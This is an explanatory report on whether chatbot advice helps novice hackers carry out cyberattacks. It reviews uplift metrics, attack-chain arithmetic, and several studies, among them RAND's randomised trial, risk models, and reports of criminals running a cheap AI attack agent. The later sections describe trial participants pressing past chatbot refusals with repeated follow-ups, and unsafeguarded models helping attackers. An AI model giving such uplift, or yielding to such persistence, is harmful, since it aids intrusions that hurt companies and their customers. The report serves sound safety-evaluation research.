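# Does chatbot advice on hacking help novices who cannot carry out an attack?

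## What is being asked, and how help to novices is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain in plain language how attacks on computers work. The companies that build them, and the governments that oversee those companies, want to know whether such explanations enable novices, people without working skill in hacking, to carry out attacks they couldn't before.

Suppose a software company announces a flaw in one of its products and publishes a fix, which some customers are slow to install. A novice asks a chatbot how attackers exploit the flaw, and the chatbot explains it correctly. The novice then finds code that exploits the flaw, runs it against a machine and gets back a one-line error. The machine may already have the fix or run a slightly different version of the product, a firewall may have dropped the connection, or the novice's own computer may lack a component the code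 needs. Each cause calls for a different next step, and a correct explanation of the flaw is not enough to identify the cause. An experienced attacker would have a hunch and a quick way to check it. The novice can paste the error back into the chatbot, which may be enough, or may only start a long exchange in which the novice cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

The question is whether a chatbot's explanation makes a novice more likely to break in, or whether carrying out the attack is still the obstacle. NIST, the US standards agency, defines knowledge as "a retrievable set of concepts within memory" and skill as "the capacity to perform an observable action" in *Getting Started with the NICE Framework*, a guide to describing cybersecurity jobs. A chatbot supplies concepts on demand, so the novice doesn't need to remember them. Execution means carrying out the steps of an attack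 on a target, including reading errors, fixing failures and adapting the plan, and it mostly takes skill.

Long before chatbots, low-skill attackers known as script kiddies ran tools written by others without understanding them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes them as unable, until recently, to exploit even known flaws without code from more skilled programmers.

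### The stages of an intrusion

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, divides most attacks into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Every stage takes both knowledge and skill, but in different proportions.

In the survey stage, the attacker gathers information about the target and looks for weaknesses. Much of this depends on knowledge, because standard tools do the scanning but the attacker has to know what to look for. Picking the one finding that matters out of a long list also takes practice. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use the weakness, for instance by emailing a malicious attachment. A good explanation or a well-written email helps a lot at this stage.

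In the breach stage, where the novice above got stuck, the attacker exploits the weakness to gain access. The idea behind an exploit may take five minutes to explain, but the exploit may still fail for reasons specific to one machine. In the last stage, affect, the attacker explores the network, takes over more accounts, and steals or destroys data. This stage depends most on practised skill. Nobody can describe an unfamiliar network in advance, so the attacker must work it out as he goes, and a clumsy move may alert the defenders.

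Together the steps form an attack chain, and every step must succeed for the intrusion to reach its goal. The defence company Lockheed Martin drew up a better-known version with seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) used that version to work out where AI might matter most. The team, at Google DeepMind, looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. Help with a stage that was already easy changes little. The difficulty of finding new flaws, writing exploits for them and deceiving people in sophisticated ways has traditionally limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

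Rodriguez and colleagues separate "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. An expert who writes twice as many phishing emails with a chatbot has gained throughput. This report is about capability uplift, because it asks whether chatbot advice helps novices carry out attacks they could not carry out without it.

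### Advice, code and agents

How much an AI helps a novice depends largely on whether it gives advice, writes code or acts as an agent. Advice is text that the user must understand and act on. With code, the user no longer has to write the program but still has to run it and interpret the results. This is roughly the position script kiddies have always been in, except that the chatbot makes the tool to order and will revise it on request. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that runs commands, reads the results and continues with little human input. If the novice in the example had used an agent, it would have read the error and tried something else, and the novice might never have seen the error.

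Findings about one kind of help do not carry over to another. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested people at the research institute RAND, and nearly all of them failed the harder exercises, with or without a 2025 chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, which solved each in under an hour. The agent also ran on newer models than the chatbot, so the form of help was not the only difference.

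In practice, a chatbot can be part adviser and part agent. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run studies of this kind. One of them, while designing a cybersecurity study, noticed that public chatbots could already run code and install tools in their own environment. The practical way to tell the two roles apart is to see whether the novice or the chatbot has to deal with error messages.

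### Uplift, and the baseline behind it

Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with AI access and what a similar person achieves with only other resources. For an attack with a clear end point, it is the share of people who succeed with AI minus the share of a comparison group who succeed without it. The baseline is whatever the comparison group is allowed to use, which may be web search, existing tools or nothing extra. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the "marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm" beyond what ordinary tools permit.

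Uplift can be zero or negative, meaning that access to AI can leave people no better off or set them back. Because the word "uplift" suggests a benefit to the attacker, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the neutral term "treatment effect" instead.

If 5% of novices complete an attack at baseline and 15% complete it with a chatbot, the absolute uplift is 10 percentage points and the relative uplift is threefold. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is also threefold, but it adds only two successful attackers per thousand who try. A rise from 50% to 60% is also 10 percentage points, but the relative uplift is only 1.2-fold.

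Vaccaro and colleagues take the relative figure as their main measure. They divide performance with AI by performance without it:

U = (human with AI) ÷ (human alone)

A ratio of 1 means no change. The ratio has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks that are scored differently. If nobody can do the task unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. One proposal is to treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has enabled someone to do a task they could not do alone.

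Small studies can easily produce a group with no successes. If nobody succeeds in a comparison group of 20 and one person succeeds in an AI group of 20, the ratio is infinite. But even if 14% of such people could succeed unaided, a group of 20 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for publishing medical trials, recommends giving both relative and absolute effects, because a relative figure alone can lead readers to overrate an effect on a rare outcome. Novices rarely complete an intrusion, so the difference in percentage points is the safer figure to start with.

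Measured uplift can depend more on the baseline than on the arithmetic. If 2% of novices succeeded with no resources, 12% with a search engine and free tools, and 15% with those plus a chatbot, the uplift would be 13 points against the first group and 3 against the second. The second comparison is the fair one, since a real novice has the internet. In 2016 the NCSC wrote that attackers of any ability tend to turn first to "commodity" tools, which are openly available and fairly simple to use. "Bespoke" tools, which require specialist knowledge, usually become commodity tools once somebody discovers their use, sometimes within days.

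A fair baseline is hard to maintain, however. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines now include AI, so a comparison group with web access may get AI help anyway. Participants can also use a chatbot at home. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that he expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group can hardly get the drug. Both kinds of AI use in the comparison group tend to make a real benefit look smaller than it is.

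A study's results may also depend on who takes part. A person can be new to hacking but fluent with chatbots, or new to both. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, and possibly more for the same person after six months of learning. Real attackers do not sign up for studies, so researchers recruit students and professionals, whose motives and patience may be quite different.

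An average over all participants can also hide who benefits. Skill-levelling means that weaker users gain more from AI than stronger ones, and skill-multiplying means the opposite. The same results can fit either term, depending on how gains are measured. If novices' success rate rises from 2% to 8% and experienced users' from 40% to 60%, novices gain more as a ratio (fourfold against 1.5-fold) but less in percentage points (6 against 20).

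### Trials, and results that show no clear difference

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to have AI access or not, so that the groups differ only in that access, apart from chance differences. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a condition in which the AI attempts the task alone. If the AI does as well alone as with a person, the person was merely passing on its output. But a high score for the AI alone does not show that a novice could make use of it.

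Researchers cannot let participants attack real victims, so they usually test them with capture the flag (CTF) exercises, in which breaking into a prepared system reveals a hidden string that proves success. CTFs are simple to score, but they are easier than real attacks because the player knows that a way in exists and usually no defender is watching.

Many of the results in this field are statistically insignificant, which means that chance could fairly easily have produced the observed difference even if AI had no effect. Such a result leaves open whether AI helps, though readers often take it as proof that it does not. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that the conventional test can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour. The study may have been too small to detect an effect. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a trial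 needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, and about 230 in each for a 95% chance. Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants in all. Of the nine earlier evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only one concerned hacking, and it had 62 volunteers from inside Meta.

Measured uplift can also be zero because the task is so hard that nobody in either group finishes it. Such a trial provides no evidence about whether chatbot advice helps novices attack easier targets.

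Vaccaro and colleagues regard a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. They ask for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, and for researchers to register their plans beforehand. They also recommend replacing reports of "no significant difference" with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect above a limit set in advance. The advice is sound, but the choice of limit matters a lot. Their example is a fivefold rise, which a trial with about 80 people per group could detect from a baseline of 5%. A trial of that size would miss a threefold rise nearly half the time.

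By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold ten times stricter than the usual one for claims of a new effect, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. A trial can hardly meet both demands without a great many participants. The existing trials are small, so readers can learn more from the size of the estimate and the range of uncertainty around it than from whether the result is called "significant".

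### Two answers, and the evidence that bears on them

On one view, novices cannot carry out attacks because they lack usable knowledge. The information was already online, but it was scattered and full of jargon, and a web page cannot answer a question about an unexpected error. A chatbot gathers the material, explains it in words the novice understands and answers follow-up questions. If this view is right, more novices should complete attacks with a chatbot than with only search and ready-made tools.

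The rival view is that explanations were always easy to find and that novices fail because they can't carry out the steps. If so, chatbots should help with the parts of an attack that can be explained but barely change the number of completed intrusions. Both sides can accept that an agent that carries out the steps itself is a different case.

Reasoning about attack chains can put an upper limit on the value of help with one stage. Trials measure people directly, on whole attacks or single parts, though always in artificial settings. In tests of AI agents, the novice's skill plays almost no part. Cybercrime forums offer a view of what beginners do with AI when no researcher has set them a task. Records of real intrusions by people with little skill can prove that something is possible, but not how many others tried and failed. A close parallel from biology is the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025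 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which gave novices either chatbots or the internet alone for eight weeks of laboratory work. Even with a correct explanation, they still had to carry out the procedures by hand.

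## The argument that execution, not knowledge, holds novices back

The case for thinking that chatbot advice does little for novices has three premises:

1. Descriptions of how attacks work are already public, in textbooks, conference talks, tutorials and published code.
2. An intrusion reaches its goal only if every step of the attack chain works.
3. Novices mostly fail at steps that a better explanation does not repair.

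If all three hold, a chatbot leaves novices better informed, but nearly all of them still fail.

This argument can hold even if chatbots are good teachers, because teaching helps only with the steps of an attack that depend on knowledge. The other steps limit how much difference teaching makes to the whole attack.

### A five-step example

Suppose an intrusion has five steps. The table gives invented chances of success at each step for a novice with a search engine and free tools, for the same novice with a chatbot's advice, and for an AI agent.

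| Step | Novice alone | With advice | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target with a weakness | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Get into a position to use the weakness | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Make the exploit work | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Move through the network | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Take the data before anyone intervenes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Whole attack** | **0.36%** | **1.3%** | **59%** |

The chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the chances of completing each of the five steps. For a novice without help, that is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0036, or about four successes per thousand attempts. Advice makes the first two steps fairly easy and raises the total to 13 per thousand. Even perfect advice on those steps could not raise it above 18 per thousand, because the chance of completing the last three steps is only 1.8%. Help that improved only the movement through the network,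 from 0.2 to 0.8, would raise the total to 14 per thousand, slightly more than advice on the first two steps does.

The agent does far better because it has no weak step. It also has to be reliable throughout. If its probability of success at each step were 0.6 instead of 0.9, it would complete only 8% of attacks.

Multiplying the chances like this is correct only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next, and in real attacks it does. A company that neglects one part of its security probably neglects others, and a novice who can repair a failed exploit can probably also find a way around a network. If two steps each succeed 30% of the time, both succeed 9% of the time if they are independent, but 30% of the time if they always succeed against the same badly defended companies. Multiplying therefore tends to underestimate how often complete intrusions happen.

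The same links between steps probably reduce the gain from advice. Of a thousand novices in the example, 200 get through the first two steps without advice and 720 get through with it. The 520 who get through only with advice are probably less able than the other 200, so the later steps will stop a larger share of them, and the true gain will be less than the 3.6-fold rise in the table.

### Cheap failures, error messages and persistence

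A 3.6-fold gain may still matter a lot if a novice loses little by failing and has many targets. At 0.36% per attempt, a novice who tries a hundred targets has a 30% chance of at least one success. At 1.3%, the chance is 73%. These figures also assume that attempts are independent, so they overstate the novice's chances. Someone who can't get into one company's network will probably have the same trouble at the next.

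Failed attacks now cost some attackers very little. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, discusses criminals who used an open-source AI agent called Cairn and left their records exposed, where researchers at the consulting firm NorForge could read them. The agent failed about 90% of the time, but it cost only $4.17 per target, or about $50 per successful break-in. A criminal can easily make more than that from stolen card details.

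Those are the costs of an agent, but a novice who works from advice mainly spends time. If each attempt in the five-step example takes an evening, the novice needs about 278 evenings per success without a chatbot and 77 with one. That is a large improvement, but 77 evenings is still enough to give a novice good reason to give up. The reply that failed attempts take little time or money is therefore much stronger for agents than for advice.

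A more direct reply is that chatbots can also help with the late steps, because they can explain error messages. The table is based on the assumption that advice doesn't change the last three chances. If advice raised them from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the novice would complete 7.2% of attacks, twenty times the figure without a chatbot. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far advice improves the steps that need skill, which arithmetic can't determine.

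Advice may help less at the late steps than at the early ones, because the chatbot can work only from what the novice tells it, and a novice may not know which details matter. Some failures also produce no message to report. For example, a defender who notices an intruder can cut off access without explaining how the intruder was detected.

Early help may also keep beginners trying when they might otherwise give up after a fruitless first evening. If they find a weak target, they may come back the next day and slowly acquire the missing skill. The five-step sum leaves this out because it describes one attempt by a person whose skill never changes. The trial at RAND found gains at the early stages, where such an effect would have to start, but it had a fixed end and so cannot show who would have carried on for another six months.

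### Whether attackers are short of skill or of time

The execution argument and these replies both rest on the assumption that a lack of ability keeps attacks rare. Another view is that ready-made tools already supply much of the skill, and that attackers mainly lack time and organisation.

Sanabria's example is the 2016 breach of Uber, which affected its drivers and customers, according to Trend Micro's *Uber Breach Exposes the Data of 57 Million Drivers and Users*. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested which leaked logins opened private collections of code on GitHub, a site where companies store software. The script found more than 100,000 that worked. The criminals ranked the organisations behind these logins by the popularity of their websites, and Uber came first. They had used only one other set of logins by the time the police arrested them, leaving more than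 99.99% unused.

Sanabria concludes that there were too few attackers to exploit all the easy targets. The two men had bought the skill they needed, so a better explanation of how to attack companies would not have helped them much. They needed more time, accomplices or automation.

One case cannot support a general claim about cybercrime, and the two men may have passed up less than the number of unused logins suggests. They went after what looked like the most valuable target first, so most of the others were probably worth less to them. A working login is also only the start of an attack, so each of the remaining companies would have needed further work.

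Even so, the case complicates the execution argument. If thousands of companies are as exposed as these were, a novice needs only enough skill to attack the weakest of them. The late steps may be much easier on such targets than in the five-step example. Sanabria thinks ordinary companies were relatively safe because there were few criminals compared with possible victims. Agents that let script kiddies attack at random would weaken that protection, and he thinks this has begun. Chatbots that only give advice add fewer attackers, since the work still takes a person's time. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* also reports a study of underground forums which found that AI benefited skilled offenders far more than inexperienced ones.

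### Ability without skill

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, also expects the number of capable attackers to grow. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on his blog, he distinguishes skill from ability, roughly the difference between knowing how to do something and being able to get it done. He writes that the two were the same for most of history, until computers separated them. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim involved some bravado, but such attacks took real skill. Script kiddies then gained ability by using other people's tools, and Schneier thinks AI is widening the gap much faster.

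Schneier and a supporter of the execution argument can agree that an agent gives its user ability without skill because it carries out the steps. Schneier adds that AI systems still do better when skilled people use them, but they need less and less direction.

His remarks about advice are less convincing. He calls AI "a universal adviser to help people do harmful things" and compares it to a doctor who could tell anyone how to poison a person without leaving a trace. The comparison works only if getting the advice is the hard part, which may be true of some crimes but is not true of hacking if the execution argument is right.

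Schneier also considers norms, which the execution argument leaves out. Doctors and engineers know how to do terrible harm but very rarely do it. He thinks this is because their long training also instils a moral code. People who get the ability without the training tend to be outsiders who are not bound by any profession's rules.

One reader of the blog suggested that training also works as a filter, because teachers fail students they consider dangerous and people with poor self-control seldom finish a ten-year course. Either way, a shortcut would give the ability to more people who are willing to do harm. The argument fits hacking less well than medicine because many skilled hackers taught themselves outside any profession. Schneier offers no data on how much norms restrain them.

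Another reader objected that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, since defences that stop one will stop them all. This is a fair point about well-defended organisations, at least while the attackers all use similar tools. But the same reader conceded that a gap that lets one of them in will let in the rest, so more attackers will mainly do more damage to companies with weak security. The Uber case suggests there are a great many such companies.

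### Looking for bottlenecks

Several research teams have tried to replace made-up probabilities with estimates. Rodriguez and colleagues developed a four-stage procedure for finding bottlenecks. First, they used records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's files on past incidents, to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws. Second, they identified the bottlenecks in each kind from incident records and experts' estimates for historical cases. Third, they selected tests of AI models that matched these bottlenecks. Finally, they ran the tests, aiming to score how much a model would cut an attacker's costs.

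The team worries most about a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to be expensive, such as finding an unknown flaw, which can take an expert months. The researchers propose tracking the cost of a "basket of cyber goods", much as statisticians track the price of a basket of groceries to measure inflation.

In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, attempted 50 hacking challenges as an agent that could run up to 30 commands on each. It solved 11: six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 of medium difficulty and one of the 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection, where it succeeded 40% of the time, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, where it succeeded about 6% of the time. It made small mistakes in its commands, fell back on generic strategies and got stuck trying minor variations of the same idea. A novice might fail in similar ways.

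Small mistakes matter so much because each command in a sequence depends on the ones before it. An agent that gets each command right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from an error, completes a sequence of 20 commands only 36% of the time. At 99% per command, it completes the sequence 82% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can produce a large jump in results, so a score from early 2025 is a poor guide to how later models perform.

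The bottleneck analysis is useful for deciding where to look, but it does not estimate a novice's chance of success and was not meant to. Much of the evidence on how attackers use AI came from established hacking groups, some of them state-backed, whose bottlenecks may be quite different from a beginner's. The researchers also tested the model alone, without a person relying on its advice.

### Nine risk models

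Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and put numbers on entire attacks. The project, led by the French non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, the researchers calculated the expected yearly loss by multiplying four factors:

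loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The method has six steps. The researchers choose the scenarios, build a model of each, and estimate the four factors assuming AI gives attackers no real help. They then choose tests of AI ability to serve as indicators, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on those tests. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

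To estimate the chance of success, they break an attack into up to 14 parts taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. As in the five-step example, every part that a model includes must succeed, but the experts estimate the chance of success at each part assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. If an attacker gets into half of the networks he tries and takes over an administrator's account in 40% of those, he does both 20% of the time, however closely the two are linked. This avoids much of the problem of treating the parts as independent. The method still counts each part as either a success or a failure, whereas a real attacker may partly succeed and leave traces that cause trouble later.

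The experts gave their estimates in a Delphi study, in which people first estimate separately, then discuss their reasons and revise. The researchers approached 43 specialists and nine agreed to take part. Each had to supply 50 estimates for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to simulate five imaginary experts.

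With the AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts said that AI was good at writing personalised emails and gathering information about their recipients. This fits the execution argument quite well, because the phishing scenario has few steps, never requires the attacker to move through a network, and depends largely on a well-written message. But a language model generated these opinions, and they may only repeat what many people had already written about AI.

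The count of seven out of nine is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, estimated losses fell. The simulated experts thought AI might mislead such attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages for no good reason.

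Neither low-skill nor high-skill attackers consistently gained more across the nine scenarios, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase. AI sometimes raised the chance of success and sometimes the number of attackers or the damage they did, so a study that measured only success rates would miss part of the effect.

The models have a gap on novices because the researchers left out scenarios they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking power stations and other critical infrastructure. If no hobbyists carry out such attacks today, the starting figures are zero, and multiplying them by an estimate of AI's effect still gives zero. But an attack that novices could not previously attempt would be the clearest case of uplift.

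### From test scores to real attacks

The weakest assumption in the nine models is that a score on a test of AI ability can be converted into a chance of success in a real attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect the two. They used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 vulnerabilities from real software. The experts had to judge how an AI's ability to solve such tasks would affect a criminal's chance of success.

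An earlier pilot study had shown that this judgement is unreliable. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, looked at a single step, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware inside a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The study showed security experts five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the researchers asked how likely the group would be to succeed if that was the hardest task its AI could solve.

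The experts' answers implied a chance of 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and 40–65% with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven people completed the exercise, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate with each task just because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. One group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical ability, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other held that CTF tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware development is "messy" and involves many connected problems. Its members also thought that using a language model effectively is a rare skill. The groups had the same information about the AI but disagreed about execution, specifically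 how much of an attack consists of problems like CTF tasks.

The pilot also does not show which kind of help produced the gain. Murray and colleagues told the experts that the criminals could use the model in any way they liked, as a chatbot or as part of an agent. The 40–65% estimate may therefore be of little use for judging how much the model helps a beginner who only asks it questions.

Errors in judgements like these grow when a model multiplies them. Suppose an expert overestimates the chance of success by half at each step of the five-step example, giving 0.75 instead of 0.5 and 0.6 instead of 0.4. No single estimate looks absurd, but the chance for the whole attack comes out at 2.7% instead of 0.36%. That error is larger than the gain the example attributes to advice. The models are still useful for finding where experts disagree, but the nine-scenario study advises against using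 the models' exact figures to make decisions.

The estimates also go out of date quickly. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by the autumn of 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. A better score reduces uncertainty about what AI can do, but not about how much it helps a criminal. For that reason, the pilot's researchers recommended running uplift studies instead of building more CTF exercises.

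## A randomised trial of novices attacking with a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to run an uplift study on hacking. Aguirre and colleagues carried it out between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had access to AI, and the rest worked without it.

The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions. The challenges involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours, according to a follow-up study by Sperisen and colleagues. They used the AI as a chatbot, so they had to carry out every step themselves.

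The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading systems of 2025. Aguirre and colleagues split participants by skill into novices and "technical" participants and analysed each group separately. Some technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, but the study was about attackers below expert level, so neither group represents professional hackers.

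### Results on whole attack chains

Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without, while the difference among technical participants was 5 points. If those figures are roughly right, chatbots helped novices more (skill-levelling). Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence for this limited, and their uplift estimates for whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

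Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. Suppose each group contains ten able novices who could finish a challenge unaided in four hours, and a chatbot cuts their time to an hour and a half. Suppose it also enables ten weaker novices to finish, in three and a half hours each. The average time with AI is then two and a half hours, so AI users appear to be 1.6 times faster, although the able novices became 2.7 times faster. Comparing only the finishers can therefore hide a benefit, but when few people finish, luck can also make a benefit appear where there is none.

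### What an insignificant result can show

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison, rather than just call their work an uplift study. In those terms, Aguirre and colleagues estimated how 2025 chatbots affected whether people below expert level completed prepared attack chains within eight hours, compared with similar people who had no AI. The trial did not directly test agents, newer models or what a beginner could do in six months.

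Even for that narrower question, the trial may have been too small to detect a substantial benefit. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there were 40 novices in each group, and 12 finished the easiest chain without AI and 19 with it. The completion rates would be 30% and about 48%, a gain of roughly 18 points. The margin of error on that gain would be about 21 points:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.21

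The plausible range would therefore run from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 39. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes a doubling of the success rate from 30% to 60%.

A trial of this size would miss a real gain of 18 points about six times in ten. The researchers would need about 110 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 185 for the 95% chance that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The larger trial would mean recruiting about 370 novices for a full day of difficult work, and any comparison with more technical people would require further recruits.

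The evidence for skill-levelling is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain gains. Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, but with 40 people in each of the four groups and middling success rates, the margin of error on that figure would be about 30 points. The chatbot could easily help technical participants more than novices.

The 18-point estimate may also be too high. With three chains and more than one tier, the researchers had several chances to find a large gain, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck. Statisticians often correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues favour lenient corrections in safety research, because strict ones can hide real dangers, and ask for results with and without correction. That seems reasonable here, as long as readers treat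 18 points as a rough figure.

The harder chains are more informative than the easiest one about absolute gains. If none of 40 novices with a chatbot finished a chain, the true success rate for such people would probably be below about 7%. So the results are good evidence against the claim that a 2025 chatbot could get most novices through a difficult attack in a day. But they can't rule out a rise in the success rate from, say, one in a thousand to one in fifty, which would matter a great deal among many thousands of would-be attackers.

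### Onboarding and execution

Novices gained most on the first questions of the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as distinct from "execution" uplift, which would have been a boost across all the tasks. They think AI access gave participants some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on.

The two kinds of uplift produce different patterns in the results. The table gives invented figures for four questions, where a participant has to answer each one to reach the next. In the onboarding case, a chatbot raises the chance of answering the first question from 50% to 90% and leaves the chance at each later question at 80%. In the execution case, it raises the chance at every question from 70% to 80%.

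| Share of novices who get past | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboarding: without AI | 50% | 40% | 32% | 26% |
| Onboarding: with AI | 90% | 72% | 58% | 46% |
| Gain in points | 40 | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| Execution: without AI | 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| Execution: with AI | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| Gain in points | 10 | 15 | 17 | 17 |

The gains are similar by the end of the chain, at 20 and 17 points, so the two cases are hard to tell apart from completed chains alone. But onboarding uplift starts large and shrinks as people drop out, while execution uplift starts small and grows. The RAND trial's pattern looks more like onboarding.

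This partly supports the execution argument. Chatbots seem to have helped novices most where a good explanation helps most, but that was not enough on the harder chains. If participants in the onboarding case answered the last three questions only 20% of the time, instead of 80%, the chatbot would raise completions from four to seven in a thousand. A trial with 40 people per group would probably record no successes in either group.

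But the same mechanism can produce a sizeable gain on an easy chain, because many of the people whom a chatbot gets past the first question can then manage the later steps and finish. Whether novices lack knowledge or the ability to carry out the attack therefore depends partly on how hard the target is. The 18-point estimate is uncertain, but it comes from the only chain that novices had a fair chance of completing.

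Chatbots may also have helped on the later questions, even though the gains were concentrated in the first ones. Far fewer people reach the late questions, so estimates there are less certain. As in the five-step example, the people who reach them with AI are also probably less able, on average, than those who get that far alone. If both groups did equally well on the late questions, the chatbot would probably have been making up for its users' lower ability.

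Aguirre and colleagues leave open how much of the onboarding effect is skill and how much is motivation. The answer affects which real attackers a chatbot would help. If it teaches the basics, it could help anybody who lacks them, but if it mainly keeps people from giving up, it would do little for a determined criminal and might keep a bored teenager trying for a week instead of an evening. RAND's advice covers both possibilities, recommending that AI companies prevent their models from enabling new would-be attackers and that businesses keep fixing known vulnerabilities and prepare for attackers who persist longer.

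### Refusals

The chatbots had safeguards that made them refuse some requests. Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals, and 40% of that half (about 16 people, or one in five AI users) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that refusals made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore measured how much a chatbot helps people when it sometimes refuses. This is the right measure for ordinary novices with standard accounts, but it probably understates how much the same models could help someone using a version without safeguards.

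Refusals might also explain part of the onboarding pattern. The first steps of an attack resemble routine network administration, so questions about them look harmless, unlike a request for a working exploit. If the models refused mostly at the later questions, novices would gain mainly at the start even if the chatbots were able to help with the rest. In that case, safeguards rather than the difficulty of acting on advice would have held some novices back.

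Randomly assigning people to the same model with or without its safeguards would test whether refusals hinder novices better than comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not. People who get further into an attack make more alarming requests, so refusals may reflect progress as well as hinder it.

### Meta's trial in 2024

An earlier trial did use a model without safeguards. Before releasing Llama 3 405B, Meta tested whether it would help attackers, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. The participants were 62 Meta employees, 31 of them experienced in offensive security. The other 31 counted as novices, but Meta accepted only people familiar with the Linux command line, so they knew much more about computers than most people.

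Each participant spent one hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine using a search engine and the chatbot. The machines came from Hack The Box, a website for practising hacking, which rated both as easy. Every attack had four phases: scanning the machine, finding a possible weakness, using it to get in, and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study's leader checked their claims against records of the commands they typed.

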